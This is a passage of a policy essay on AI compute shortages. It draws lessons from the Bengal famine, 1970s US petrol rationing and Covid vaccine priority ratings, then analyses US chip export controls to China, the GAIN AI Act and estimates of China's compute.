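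The critics worry that a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy, as Bowbrick argues in *The causes of famine*. If the district in the example has only 900 bags, giving money to the poor villagers lets them outbid somebody else but doesn't produce the missing 100 bags. Bowbrick says the Bengal government's own grain purchases, some of them for famine relief, were a major reason prices rose in 1943.

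### The search for hidden rice

For months, ministers and officials in London, Delhi and Calcutta insisted that Bengal had enough rice and that hoarders were hiding it. Their claim was cruder than Sen's, though he also gave speculation a large role. The government then tested the claim by searching for the rice. In June 1943 it set up local committees, helped by 30,000 temporary workers, to search the countryside. In August it sent 2,850 officers to inspect 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah in two days.

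They found very little. Stocks in the districts came to just over 300,000 tons, almost all of which their owners needed, and Calcutta had enough for about a month. Officials prosecuted 622 people for hoarding and profiteering in July, but only 43 of the cases involved rice. Searchers may have missed some stores, but Ó Gráda points out that if traders had been holding back large amounts, prices should have fallen further when the next good harvest arrived and they had to sell.

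The belief in hidden rice did great harm. On 31 July Britain's war cabinet decided that hoarding had caused the shortage and that imports would not solve it. It offered at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which would wait in Ceylon for instructions, and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley. Together these came to 15 per cent of even the merchant's low estimate of the shortage. In September the cabinet refused to divert ships from the war to bring more before the next harvest. The order of events in Bengal is a warning to people who now believe that idle chips could end the compute shortage. Officials assumed that hidden stocks existed, resisted sending more food on that assumption, and kept resisting after the searches had failed.

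Other provinces had food but kept most of it. The government in Delhi had planned for Bengal to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India in the year from December 1942. In the first seven months it received 44,000 tons, about a fifth of what even deliveries would have brought by then. Neighbouring Bihar banned food exports without a permit. In early June rice cost 30.5 rupees a maund in one Bengal market, about 18 in Bihar and 6.25 in distant Sind. In an open market, traders would have moved rice to Bengal until most of the price difference disappeared.

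The geography of the famine gives Sen some support. The harvest failed worst in western Bengal, where the crop fell by more than half in several districts. But nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths occurred in the east, which normally depended on food from elsewhere. When Ó Gráda compared 24 districts, the size of the local fall in farm output did not help explain where death rates rose most. Crowded districts and those with high death rates before the famine tended to suffer more.

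The two sides now agree on some points. In Ó Gráda's summary, Sen argues that wartime conditions turned a minor shortfall into a disaster. Ó Gráda himself thinks that the shortage was real, though too poorly recorded to measure, and that Bengal might have coped with it in peacetime. He calls the famine "the product of wartime priorities". Bowbrick accepts that inflation had some effect on food prices but thinks it was tiny compared with the effect of the shortage. The size of the harvest is still disputed, as is whether better distribution alone could have prevented most of the deaths.

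The total supply of rice need not have collapsed on either side's figures. If the merchant was right, a gap of about a tenth was enough to leave some people with almost nothing, because those with money or official protection did not cut back in proportion. Compute buyers at the back of the queue face the same arithmetic, though with far less at stake. If the supply of chips is 5 per cent below demand, and long contracts fully protect the buyers who account for 80 per cent of that demand, the remaining buyers will get a quarter less than they want.

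### Petrol queues in 1974

In August 1943 Bengal's government capped the price of rice, and many dealers stopped selling because they could no longer buy it for less than the cap. Thirty years later a price ceiling emptied many American petrol stations, though the country was only slightly short of fuel.

President Nixon froze prices in 1971, and the controls on oil products outlasted most of the others. In October 1973 Arab producers began an oil embargo, and by January the world price of oil had tripled. The controls kept pump prices below the level at which demand would have matched supply. By February 1974 Americans were getting about 9 per cent less petrol than the earlier trend implied, according to *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer, 2026).

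An American Automobile Association survey that month found that 10 per cent of petrol stations had run out, 28 per cent were limiting purchases and 62 per cent were operating normally. In Connecticut and Massachusetts more than 90 per cent of stations were out of fuel or limiting sales, but none were in Idaho, Montana, Utah, Wyoming or Hawaii. Drivers in parts of Connecticut and Maryland queued for up to five miles while Texas had more than enough petrol.

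Albrecht and colleagues explain this pattern with a simple model. In an open market, petrol becomes more expensive where it is short, so suppliers send more of it there. When the same maximum price applies everywhere, suppliers have no reason to favour places that are short, and they fill the cheapest orders first. Suppose ten towns each want 100 tankers at the legal price, but there are only 910 tankers. If nine of the towns cost a cent less per gallon to supply than the tenth, those nine get all they want and the tenth gets ten tankers. A national shortage of 9 per cent then leaves one town 90 per cent short, and a two-cent change in delivery costs could move that shortage to another town.

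Suppliers had less freedom than they do in the model. A law passed in late 1973 required them to share out fuel according to customers' past purchases. If a supplier had 90 per cent as much petrol as in 1972, each customer was to get 90 per cent of what it had bought that year, with exceptions for defence, farming and other essential services. In 1975 GAO, Congress's audit office, noted that officials could find a supplier for a business that had not existed in 1972.

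The sharing rule looks fair and should have prevented the extreme result in the ten towns, but it could still put petrol in the wrong places because it was based on past purchases instead of current demand. Suppose a suburb and a holiday resort each bought 100 tankers of petrol in 1972 and now get 91. People cancel their holidays because they worry about finding fuel on the road, and demand at the resort falls to 70. The suburb has grown, and demand there is now 110. The resort has 21 tankers too many and the suburb has 19 too few, so people in the suburb queue even though there is enough petrol for everyone at the legal price.

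Albrecht and colleagues estimate that the fall in the total quantity of petrol cost consumers about 2 per cent of what they had spent on it before the crisis, and that sending petrol to the wrong places cost them a further 2.2 to 17.7 per cent. The range is wide because nobody knows how much a driver with an almost empty tank would have paid. The estimate is also uncertain because the survey recorded whether stations were open but not how many gallons they sold. The researchers assumed that stations operating normally sold about 6 per cent more than before the crisis and the others about a third less. The loss would be smaller if the true difference between stations was smaller.

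### What drivers paid by waiting

Drivers who got petrol at the legal price also had to queue for it. Frech and Lee (1987), in *The Welfare Cost of Rationing-By-Queuing Across Markets*, estimated the loss from dividing petrol badly between urban and rural California in the crises of 1973–74 and 1979. They calculated a full price by adding the value of the time spent waiting to the price at the pump. If officials had divided the petrol well, the full price would have been about the same everywhere. It was higher in the cities, where drivers waited longer, so moving some petrol there from rural areas would have made drivers better off overall.

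Albrecht and colleagues report that this line of research found queuing could waste more than price controls saved drivers at the pump. Deacon and Sonstelie (1989), in *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting*, estimated that for every dollar the price ceiling transferred from sellers to buyers, buyers used up $1.16 in the effort to get it. Part of the waste came from drivers buying more petrol on each visit, which is sensible after an hour's wait but uses resources without adding to the country's supply.

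These are averages, and some drivers gained. A retired person with a free morning could save money by queuing, while a plumber might lose more in wages than a full tank of petrol was worth.

### The audit of the allocation programme

An even smaller shortage caused more trouble in 1979. The revolution in Iran interrupted the country's oil exports. GAO's *Iranian Oil Cutoff* (1979) reports that in the first four months of the year the United States had 600,000 to 700,000 fewer barrels of crude oil a day than its 1978 average. Petrol supplies fell by only about 3.5 per cent, but at the worst point, in June, almost every petrol station in New Jersey, Connecticut and New York City closed.

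Many drivers blamed the oil companies. GAO found no evidence that the companies had created the shortage of crude oil. But Verleger (1979) found that refinery output fell short of expected sales in the second quarter and that companies cut deliveries, so stocks built up while customers went short. In *Phantom Allocations and the Coming Heating Oil Shortage*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank opposed to much regulation, put most of the blame on the allocation rules.

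Those rules still tied petrol stations to their old suppliers. GAO's *Gasoline Allocation* (1980), an audit of the programme, explains how they worked. Each supplier first met certain defence and farming needs, then sold its other customers nationwide the same fraction of their past purchases. It also set aside 5 per cent of its petrol for state governments to use in emergencies and hardship cases.

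The audit's subtitle described the programme as "chaotic". Emergency plans were incomplete and out of date. The Department of Energy had too few staff, poor information and unclear guidance, and many firms appeared to be breaking the rules. The states were not ready for the many requests for their 5 per cent. GAO still wanted to repair the programme rather than abolish it, because the government had no other way to share out a shortage smaller than 20 per cent. At a hearing that July, fuel dealers, oil companies and officials complained that the programme had made matters worse, as recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Department of Energy gasoline-allocation program* (1980).

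GAO's *Effects in Washington, D.C., Area of 1979 Gasoline Shortage* (1980) found that the Washington area received proportionately less petrol than the country as a whole, mainly because its suppliers had less to deliver. A station tied to a supplier that was short of petrol had less to sell. The Department of Energy and the oil companies could have moved petrol in from elsewhere, but neither did, and the department had never worked out how bad a local shortage had to be before it should act.

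Petrol was scarce in both crises, but a shortage of 3.5 per cent does not explain why almost every station in a state would close. Much of the damage came from holding the price down and then allocating the fuel by a formula that could not keep up with changes in demand. Panic buying and company stocks probably added to the damage, so the studies do not show how much of it the formula alone caused.

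A similar formula would suit compute even less well, because demand for it changes much faster. If a government had given each AI company a fixed fraction of the chips it used in 2023, it would have protected the companies that were large then and given nothing to startups founded since, unless officials granted them exceptions. TSMC's preference for customers with a long record of steady orders already has a slightly similar effect. Officials can at least apply a formula within days, without judging thousands of applications, but somebody then needs the authority, information and willingness to correct it.

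### Priority for American vaccines

During the Covid-19 pandemic the United States used a more selective rule, giving vaccine makers priority under the Defense Production Act for the equipment and materials they needed. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) describes how vaccine makers, like wartime tank factories, passed their priority ratings on to their suppliers, who could not charge more for rated orders.

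Moderna, Johnson & Johnson, AstraZeneca, Novavax and the Sanofi-GSK partnership had rated government contracts in the first round. Pfizer refused a rating, and in July 2020 it agreed to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion without one and without letting officials watch production. Later it had trouble getting materials, perhaps because suppliers were serving its rivals first, and its chief executive asked for help. It received a rating in December, when it was about to deliver one of the first two vaccines authorised in the United States. Until then its orders had ranked behind those of companies whose vaccines American regulators still had not authorised a year later.

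Other patients lost out too. Catalent, which fills medicine vials under contract, had to break an agreement to package a drug for thyroid eye disease because a rated vaccine order came first. Nobody knows how many similar contracts suppliers broke.

The policy as a whole got vaccines to Americans quickly. By the end of February 2021, factories in the United States had supplied about 103 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna, more than any other country had made of the main Western vaccines. The ratings were only part of the reason, because the government had also paid companies to build factories before they knew whether their vaccines worked. *The Real Vaccine Procurement Problem* (Bown and Bollyky, 2021) says only that the Act "may have helped" to relieve bottlenecks.

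### How a priority became a shortage abroad

Foreign vaccine makers needed many of the same supplies, including the giant plastic bags that line the tanks in which some vaccines grow. In May 2021 ABEC, an American manufacturer, was taking 16 to 18 weeks to deliver the bags, and customers told it they were waiting 10 to 12 months for bags.

Suppose a supplier makes 100 bags a month, and American and foreign factories order 60 each. If the supplier treats them equally, each group gets 50. If the American orders have a priority rating, the Americans get 60 and the foreigners get 40. The foreign factories' shortage doubles from 10 bags to 20, although no law stops the supplier from exporting. If rated orders grow to 100, foreign buyers get nothing, just as they would under an export ban. With the original orders, the rating would make no difference if the supplier could make 120 bags.

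In February 2021 the Biden administration publicised its use of the Act to help Pfizer. Two months later the head of the Serum Institute of India, a large producer of the AstraZeneca vaccine, accused the administration of imposing an "export embargo" on materials. President Macron of France made a similar accusation. Bown calls these accusations incorrect because the United States had not banned exports of these supplies. Foreign companies that missed their delivery targets had a reason to blame the United States rather than their own planning.

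Still, the complaint had some basis. American officials were dividing scarce materials among factories whose needs they could see, and they knew much less about factories in India or Europe. Bown concludes that the resulting global allocation was almost certainly not the best one. Officials later began to consult their European and Indian counterparts and sent some materials to the Serum Institute and Germany's CureVac.

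Some of the American plants with priority also produced vaccines that nobody could use. An Emergent BioSolutions factory made the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines until March 2021, when it had to close for four months because of poor manufacturing practices. About 300 million doses reportedly had to be thrown away, some because they were contaminated and others because they had expired. Officials could not have known this when they issued the ratings, but some of the materials would have done more good almost anywhere else.

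Nobody has measured how many doses foreign factories lost because of the ratings. By the end of 2021, factories in India had made 1.6 billion doses and those in the European Union more than 2.5 billion, compared with about a billion in the United States. India's Serum Institute alone made 40 per cent more than all the American plants. So the ratings did not stop large-scale production abroad. Without them, though, India might have made even more doses, or made them sooner, and a few months' delay mattered a great deal in the spring of 2021.

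Demand for the supplies was also enormous regardless of the rules. AstraZeneca had chosen the same equipment for about 20 factories worldwide, so they all depended on the same suppliers. India did not subsidise its vaccine makers until April 2021. In June the United States removed the ratings from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi-GSK. Bown told FreightWaves, a shipping news site, that there would still be "massive demand" for very little equipment. He leaves the size of each cause to further research, so the claim that the ratings acted like an export ban is plausible but unproven.

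A better-funded effort to increase supplies would have reduced the conflict. In October 2020 the government gave Cytiva, a major supplier to vaccine makers, $32 million to expand production of materials such as cell-culture liquids and mixing bags. Bown thinks this was probably too little, and officials did not yet know which other materials would run short. The ban on charging more for rated orders may have made things worse, because a supplier that expects low prices to last has less reason to build another production line.

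The American priority also affected where companies expanded. The contracts gave the US government the first doses made in American plants, and companies were unsure when they could export. Bown thinks this uncertainty helped persuade them to set up separate supply chains abroad. Pfizer, its German partner BioNTech and Moderna added far more capacity in Europe than in the United States during 2021, and the European Union overtook the United States in total doses supplied that May.

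## Whether export controls leave more chips at home

American priority ratings left foreign vaccine makers with fewer supplies, although that was not their purpose. Some supporters of export controls on AI do want to keep scarce chips at home. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, originally to slow China's development of advanced AI. As compute ran short, some supporters also argued that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American users.

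Transformer quotes a simple version of the argument from Gregory Allen, an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). He argued that since 2022 many more customers have wanted Nvidia's chips than TSMC could supply, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere, usually in the United States. Nvidia maintained that selling the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, had no effect on its other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, was not convinced, because the H20 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips use the same components and come from the same factories, so Nvidia could in theory make Blackwells for Americans instead.

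### How an export can displace an American order

IFP, which wrote its March 2026 report to help officials apply "America First" rules on compute, offers the most detailed way to test the claim. An export can take a finished chip that an American customer would have bought, or it can use manufacturing capacity that would have produced a similar or better chip for an American customer. IFP sets three conditions for the second kind of displacement:

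- Chinese and American orders need at least one of the same inputs.
- At least one of those shared inputs is scarce.
- If the Chinese order disappeared, the input would go into chips for American customers.

The H200, the best chip that Nvidia may sell to China, clearly meets the first condition. It uses the same kind of memory stack as the more powerful B200, so Nvidia can move stacks from one chip to the other without any change by its suppliers. The H200 competes less directly for supplies with Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin. Rubin chips need newer memory and a different TSMC process, but SK Hynix and Micron make both generations of memory with the same basic manufacturing process, and TSMC's advanced processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools. Suppliers plan their output months ahead, so a short run of H200s might reduce Rubin output only slightly, while steady production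 could delay the conversion of older lines.

Wafers, memory and packaging were all in short supply in 2026, which satisfies the second condition. The contractor Amkor reportedly packages most of the H200s for China, which somewhat reduces demand on TSMC's own packaging lines but doesn't ease the wafer or memory shortages.

For the third condition, IFP points out that about three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. It also cites Nvidia, which made about 250,000 new H200s for China in early 2026, then stopped in March because Beijing had not approved the imports. Nvidia reportedly moved the capacity to Vera Rubin chips, mainly for American customers. This is stronger evidence than a forecast, but it is one decision by one company, and within weeks Huang said that H200 production was starting again.

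### The memory arithmetic

An H200 has six memory stacks and a B200 has eight. If memory is the limit, IFP's calculation for each H200 is:

- B200s lost: 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75
- computing power lost: 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations a second
- computing power China gains: 1,979 trillion operations a second
- loss divided by gain: about 1.7

100,000 H200s use as much memory as about 75,000 B200s, and the United States loses about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. The ratio is above one because a B200 does more arithmetic with each stack of memory. Stopping H200 production would therefore increase both the world's total computing power and America's share of it. IFP's ratio is almost two for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3, and about 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200. These comparisons are rougher because the chips use different number formats.

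All these ratios are upper bounds because they assume that memory makers can't produce any more stacks, even if Nvidia wants them, and that all the freed memory goes into chips for American users. The table varies those assumptions and adds cases in which the chips already exist or there is nowhere to run them.

| If China gets 100,000 fewer H200s | Extra chips in use in the US | US gain for each unit of computing power China forgoes |
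|---|---|---|
| Memory is fixed and every B200 goes to a US user | 75,000 B200s | 1.7 |
| Memory is fixed and three-quarters of the B200s go to US users | about 56,000 B200s | 1.3 |
| Suppliers would have replaced half the memory, and every B200 goes to a US user | 37,500 B200s | 0.85 |
| The H200s are in stock and US users want them all | 100,000 H200s | 1.0 |
| The H200s are in stock and no US user wants them | none | 0 |
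| US buyers have no powered buildings to spare | none | 0 |

The last row roughly fits late 2025, when power was the tighter limit. The first two rows fit 2026 better. The same export could therefore take no compute from American users in one year and a lot in the next.

Even the upper bound is small compared with the growth of the market. The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 used enough memory for 187,500 B200s, or about 430,000 H100-equivalents, which the world's stock was growing by every eight days. IFP thinks the rules would allow at most about a million H200s to go to China, which would displace up to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about a month's growth. A month's growth would hardly matter to a company planning for 2028. But 430,000 H100-equivalents is more than twice what the 10,000 university researchers in the earlier example would need, so who gets the freed chips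 matters a great deal.

### Chips that already exist

IFP found only weak evidence that selling existing H200s to China would deprive American customers of chips, since those customers had shown little interest in buying the hundreds of thousands that Nvidia had in stock. But it used a strict test, under which an export displaces an American order if even one American customer would have bought the chip at the price offered to China.

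A small American company that faced online sellers' prices might have wanted H200s at the Chinese price of about $27,000 but never had the chance to buy them at that price. Outsiders can't check this because Nvidia's prices are private. IFP suggests that officials ask exporters about recent enquiries from American customers and treat missing answers as a possible reason to refuse a licence.

Customers may not volunteer the information either. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports export controls, told Transformer that AI companies avoid speaking out because Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line".

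Refusing a licence after the chips are made also does less for American supply than refusing it before, because memory already inside an H200 can't go into a B200. The refusal leaves the United States with an H200, which is useful only if somebody wants it and has somewhere to install it.

### The right to buy first

The GAIN AI Act would have directly applied the argument that each chip sold abroad leaves one fewer at home. In October 2025, the Senate passed a version sponsored by Republican senator Jim Banks as part of the annual defence bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

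The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the separate bill that Banks introduced in November, shows how the right of first refusal would have worked. Before exporting advanced data-centre chips to China or another country of concern, a seller would have had to offer them to American buyers in a public notice and wait at least 15 business days for requests. An American buyer who requested some or all of the chips would have had preference if they took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.

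The seller also had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for that chip or one made in a similar way, that it could not foresee the export causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for Americans over the next 12 months, and that it was not offering foreigners better prices or terms. An honest exporter of newly made chips would have struggled to certify the second point in a year when TSMC was turning customers away, so the bill could have worked almost like a ban on exporting those chips.

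Brookings worried that the public notices would help foreign chipmakers, who would learn of pending American sales and could use the information in their own negotiations. The November bill would have let sellers keep customers' names, prices and delivery dates private, but rivals would still have learned that a batch of chips was for sale.

Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the bill, with White House support, and congressional negotiators left it out of the final defence law in late 2025. On 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate hearing that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, reports that Banks then reminded Huang that he had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he didn't recall the remark or know the details of the bill.

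### The January 2026 rule

On 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security turned President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China into a rule. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider licence applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming they should be denied, as before. The rule also included part of the idea behind the GAIN AI Act.

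An exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". It must also certify that the exports won't divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The total computing power of a chip model sent to China can't exceed 50 per cent of what American customers have received of the same model. Other conditions concern security, such as keeping the chips from military users and having an independent American laboratory test them.

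IFP assumes that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s by the end of 2025, three-quarters of them to the United States. The cap, at half the American share, would then allow exports of roughly 790,000 chips. The cap is a poor measure of shortage because it counts all American purchases since the model's launch. If Americans bought a chip in large numbers in 2024 but no longer want it, the cap still allows many to be exported, even if making more uses memory needed for the newer chips Americans want.

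The promise not to divert capacity fits the problem better but is hard to enforce. IFP notes that the promise covers advanced phone, gaming and server chips as well as AI chips. Officials could read it strictly and refuse a licence because a new H200 delayed an American order for any of these chips, or read it loosely, call long waits "normal lead times" and approve almost anything. The rule gives no method for choosing between these readings. Nvidia also cannot see what TSMC would have made for another customer, so officials would have to ask TSMC and the memory makers.

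In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures on how officials had applied the policy. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) states that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Bureau approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

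Licences for newly made H200s should have failed IFP's test during those months. The approvals may have been mainly for Nvidia's unsold stock, or officials may have read the rule loosely.

AMD's approvals are harder to explain. Mathur lists three in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, totalling roughly 225,000 chips, while IFP had estimated that the cap would allow AMD to export only about 30,000 MI325X chips. AMD may have sold more MI325X chips in the United States than IFP assumed, or some licences may cover other models. The cap also applies to exports rather than approvals, so the numbers don't prove that anyone broke the rule.

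Actual deliveries were much smaller. Mathur notes that many approved orders are listed in the records as not shipped. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, or about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China, even those with licences. Unless it had sold most of its old stock elsewhere, it could have filled these orders without making any new H200s. Most of the loss to American users probably came from the extra chips Nvidia made because it expected Chinese orders.

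### The measures in the 2026 defence bill

Congress is now considering three other measures, which deal less with who buys first. The Senate included all three in its version of the defence bill in July 2026.

The AI Overwatch Act would restrict exports of the most advanced chips. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the first version after Trump allowed H200 sales, and his committee approved it by 42 votes to two in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). That version treated chips somewhat like weapons, giving congressional committees 30 days to review an export licence and Congress the power to block it.

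The version in the defence bill is meant to stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, Eastland reports. It is also meant to keep Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely in foreign data centres, a practice that a Commerce Department rule began to restrict in November. The H200 would probably remain eligible for a licence. A House amendment from June (House Rules Committee, 2026) sets one threshold for restricted chips at 21,000 points of processing performance, the same as the upper limit in the January rule. Since Trump already opposed selling Blackwells to China, the act would protect American supply mainly against a future change of policy.

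The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. If this stopped smuggling, some of the chips now being smuggled might go to American buyers instead. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be technically possible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report where Nvidia's chips are.

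Under the Match Act, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and then impose controls on foreign companies. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing equipment already in China, so companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission to do it. The act would limit how many chips China can make, but it would not directly give Americans any more chips.

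On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the three measures to the final defence bill. As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the bill's final text and Congress had not passed it. The White House had signalled support for some of the measures, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*. The measures are likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the administration could still lobby for changes.

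### Who gets the freed chips

Chips that don't go to China go to other customers. When Nvidia moved capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, the chips were for customers who had ordered Rubins. IFP notes that every major American cloud company and leading AI lab buys Blackwell and Rubin chips. These buyers include the companies that already own most of the world's compute, and Nvidia's decision gave no priority to hospitals, universities or emergency forecasters.

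Some of the benefit might still reach smaller users, because a big lab that gets new chips may rent fewer old ones, and rents may fall slightly. But in the earlier example with 100 chips, the modelling team was last in line for any new ones. Export controls that add a month's growth to American supply would probably leave smaller users last in line too.

The GAIN AI Act would have helped small buyers a little more, because an American buyer could have claimed part of a shipment without having to take all of it. A university group could have asked for 16 H200s without meeting the minimum orders that cloud companies impose. But at $27,000 per chip, it would have needed $432,000 before paying for servers and electricity.

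The bill would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese customers, but it specifically denied officials any power to "allocate, prioritize, or otherwise select" one American buyer over another. If several Americans wanted the same chips, Nvidia would have chosen among them. Putting a hospital ahead of Meta would take a separate set-aside.

### How the case changes with the diagnosis

The case that export controls help American users is strongest if the shortage is one of supply. When factories are full, fewer orders from China mean more or better chips for everyone else. The gain is limited to the capacity that China would have used. Controls also remove some of the demand that might persuade manufacturers to build more factories, but this matters little while TSMC can't meet existing demand.

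If the shortage is a problem of allocation, moving chips from China to the United States is an improvement only if the American uses are more urgent. Suppose a Chinese hospital loses 1,000 chips and an American company uses them to rank videos. American supply has increased, but a less urgent use has replaced a more urgent one. Many governments choose to count only their own citizens' needs. Even by that standard, controls solve the problem only if the freed chips reach urgent American users.

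Selling the chips could sometimes do more for those users. The US government is supposed to receive 25 per cent of the revenue from H200 sales to China. On $2.4 billion of sales, that would be $600 million, enough to buy about 22,000 H200s for public research at the price Chinese buyers pay. The January rule doesn't reserve the money for compute, so Congress would have to decide to spend it that way. Buying these chips would also do nothing to reduce any harm from the 89,000 sold to China.

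People who don't expect a lasting shortage have little reason to support export limits for the sake of American customers. They can also argue that Chinese orders help chipmakers through periods of weak demand. If a glut follows the boom, selling surplus chips to China would not leave American customers with fewer chips than they want.

The diagnosis also affects the most common objection to controls, lost revenue. Thomas Howell, the trade lawyer who opposed the GAIN AI Act for CSIS, warns that losing foreign sales would leave American chipmakers with less money for innovation. This objection is serious if factories have spare capacity, but if they are full, Nvidia can use the same memory in other chips. It loses no revenue by giving up 100,000 H200s at $27,000 each if the 75,000 B200s it can make instead sell for at least $36,000 each. So the more chips controls free for Americans, the less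 revenue Nvidia will probably lose.

### The security case

Many supporters of controls argue that advanced chips would strengthen China's armed forces and its AI industry, an argument that doesn't depend on a chip shortage in the United States. Mast told his committee that the issue was "the future of military warfare". Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that expert witnesses at a House hearing in January doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that more American chips could greatly advance its AI and military ambitions.

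Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling China these chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", The Business Times' *US House panel advances bill to give Congress authority* reports. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it also has a commercial interest in the question. IFP is concerned because a million H200s would provide about four times as much AI computing power as China could produce domestically in 2026.

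The security conditions on sales may not be enough to keep chips from the Chinese military. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist. According to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Alibaba and ByteDance suggested edits to the proposed licence conditions. It is unclear whether officials adopted any of them. The Commerce Department said that the final conditions protected national security and that consulting applicants was normal.

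The security case and the shortage case can lead to opposite decisions. If H200s are sitting unsold and no American wants them, the shortage case gives no reason to keep them from China, but the security case still does. A B200 sold to France takes as much memory from American users as one sold to China, but the security case hardly applies because France is an ally. A consistent policy of "Americans first" would have to restrict sales to allies too. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was a partial step toward such a policy. Howell describes it as intended to keep at least half of American companies' AI chip production for domestic users, with tight limits on sales to most countries outside a small group of close allies. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before it took effect.

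### What critics of the security case fear

Nvidia and AMD argue that broad restrictions would encourage China to develop its own AI chips faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which relays a Politico story. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saw merit in keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Howell adds that foreign companies may "design out" American technology by replacing every American part, and American controls would then no longer apply to the finished product.

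Beijing's behaviour weakens this argument. In early 2026 the Chinese government held up H200 imports after Washington had agreed to allow them, so it probably wants a domestic chip industry whatever Washington does. Chinese companies seem more willing to keep buying American chips, judging by Alibaba's request for about 950,000. Refusing those orders gives Alibaba more reason to buy from Huawei, although Huawei can benefit only as far as it can increase production.

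European leaders have urged Washington not to impose the Match Act's restrictions on Dutch and Japanese equipment makers, Mint reports. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. China also objected when the Senate added the measures to the defence bill, Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

Allies could also find it harder to get compute. The GAIN AI Act offered trusted American companies an exemption from some export licences, to make it easier to supply their own data centres in friendly countries. To qualify, a company had to keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States. This would have had little effect on a company that already builds mostly at home, but it would have limited how far the company could expand abroad if American sites ran out of electricity. European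 customers would have had to wait for American capacity or find another supplier. Vaccine makers facing similar uncertainty built separate supply chains in Europe within a year, but chipmakers could not do so nearly as fast.

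## China's shortage under chip controls

China is a useful test of both explanations because foreign governments limit its supply of chips, while its own government has unusual power to decide who gets them. If supply matters more, Chinese AI companies should stay behind however well the country uses its chips. If allocation matters more, Beijing should be able to make up much of the difference. The test is imperfect because Beijing has held up imports of some chips that Washington was willing to let China buy, and Chinese companies have less money to spend than American ones.

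### The size of the gap

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. This excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. It separately estimates that smuggled chips add about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or another 3 per cent of the world total. That number is very uncertain, and at the top of its range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

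Official figures are roughly consistent with these estimates. China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, so this equals about 800,000 H100s if officials counted 8-bit operations, or about 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit ones.

In October 2026, IFP, the think tank that studied H200 exports, published a newer, larger estimate in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*. The paper put China's total compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, ServerNews reports. About 24 per cent came from chips rented abroad and 22 per cent from smuggled ones, according to Mint. Nearly half of China's compute therefore came through channels that Washington was trying to close.

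IFP also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI models as China. The American lead in compute of all kinds is smaller. *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter, cites Epoch AI data showing that the United States received about 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied worldwide between 2022 and June 2026 and China less than 10 per cent, a ratio of more than seven to one.

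### What Chinese factories can make

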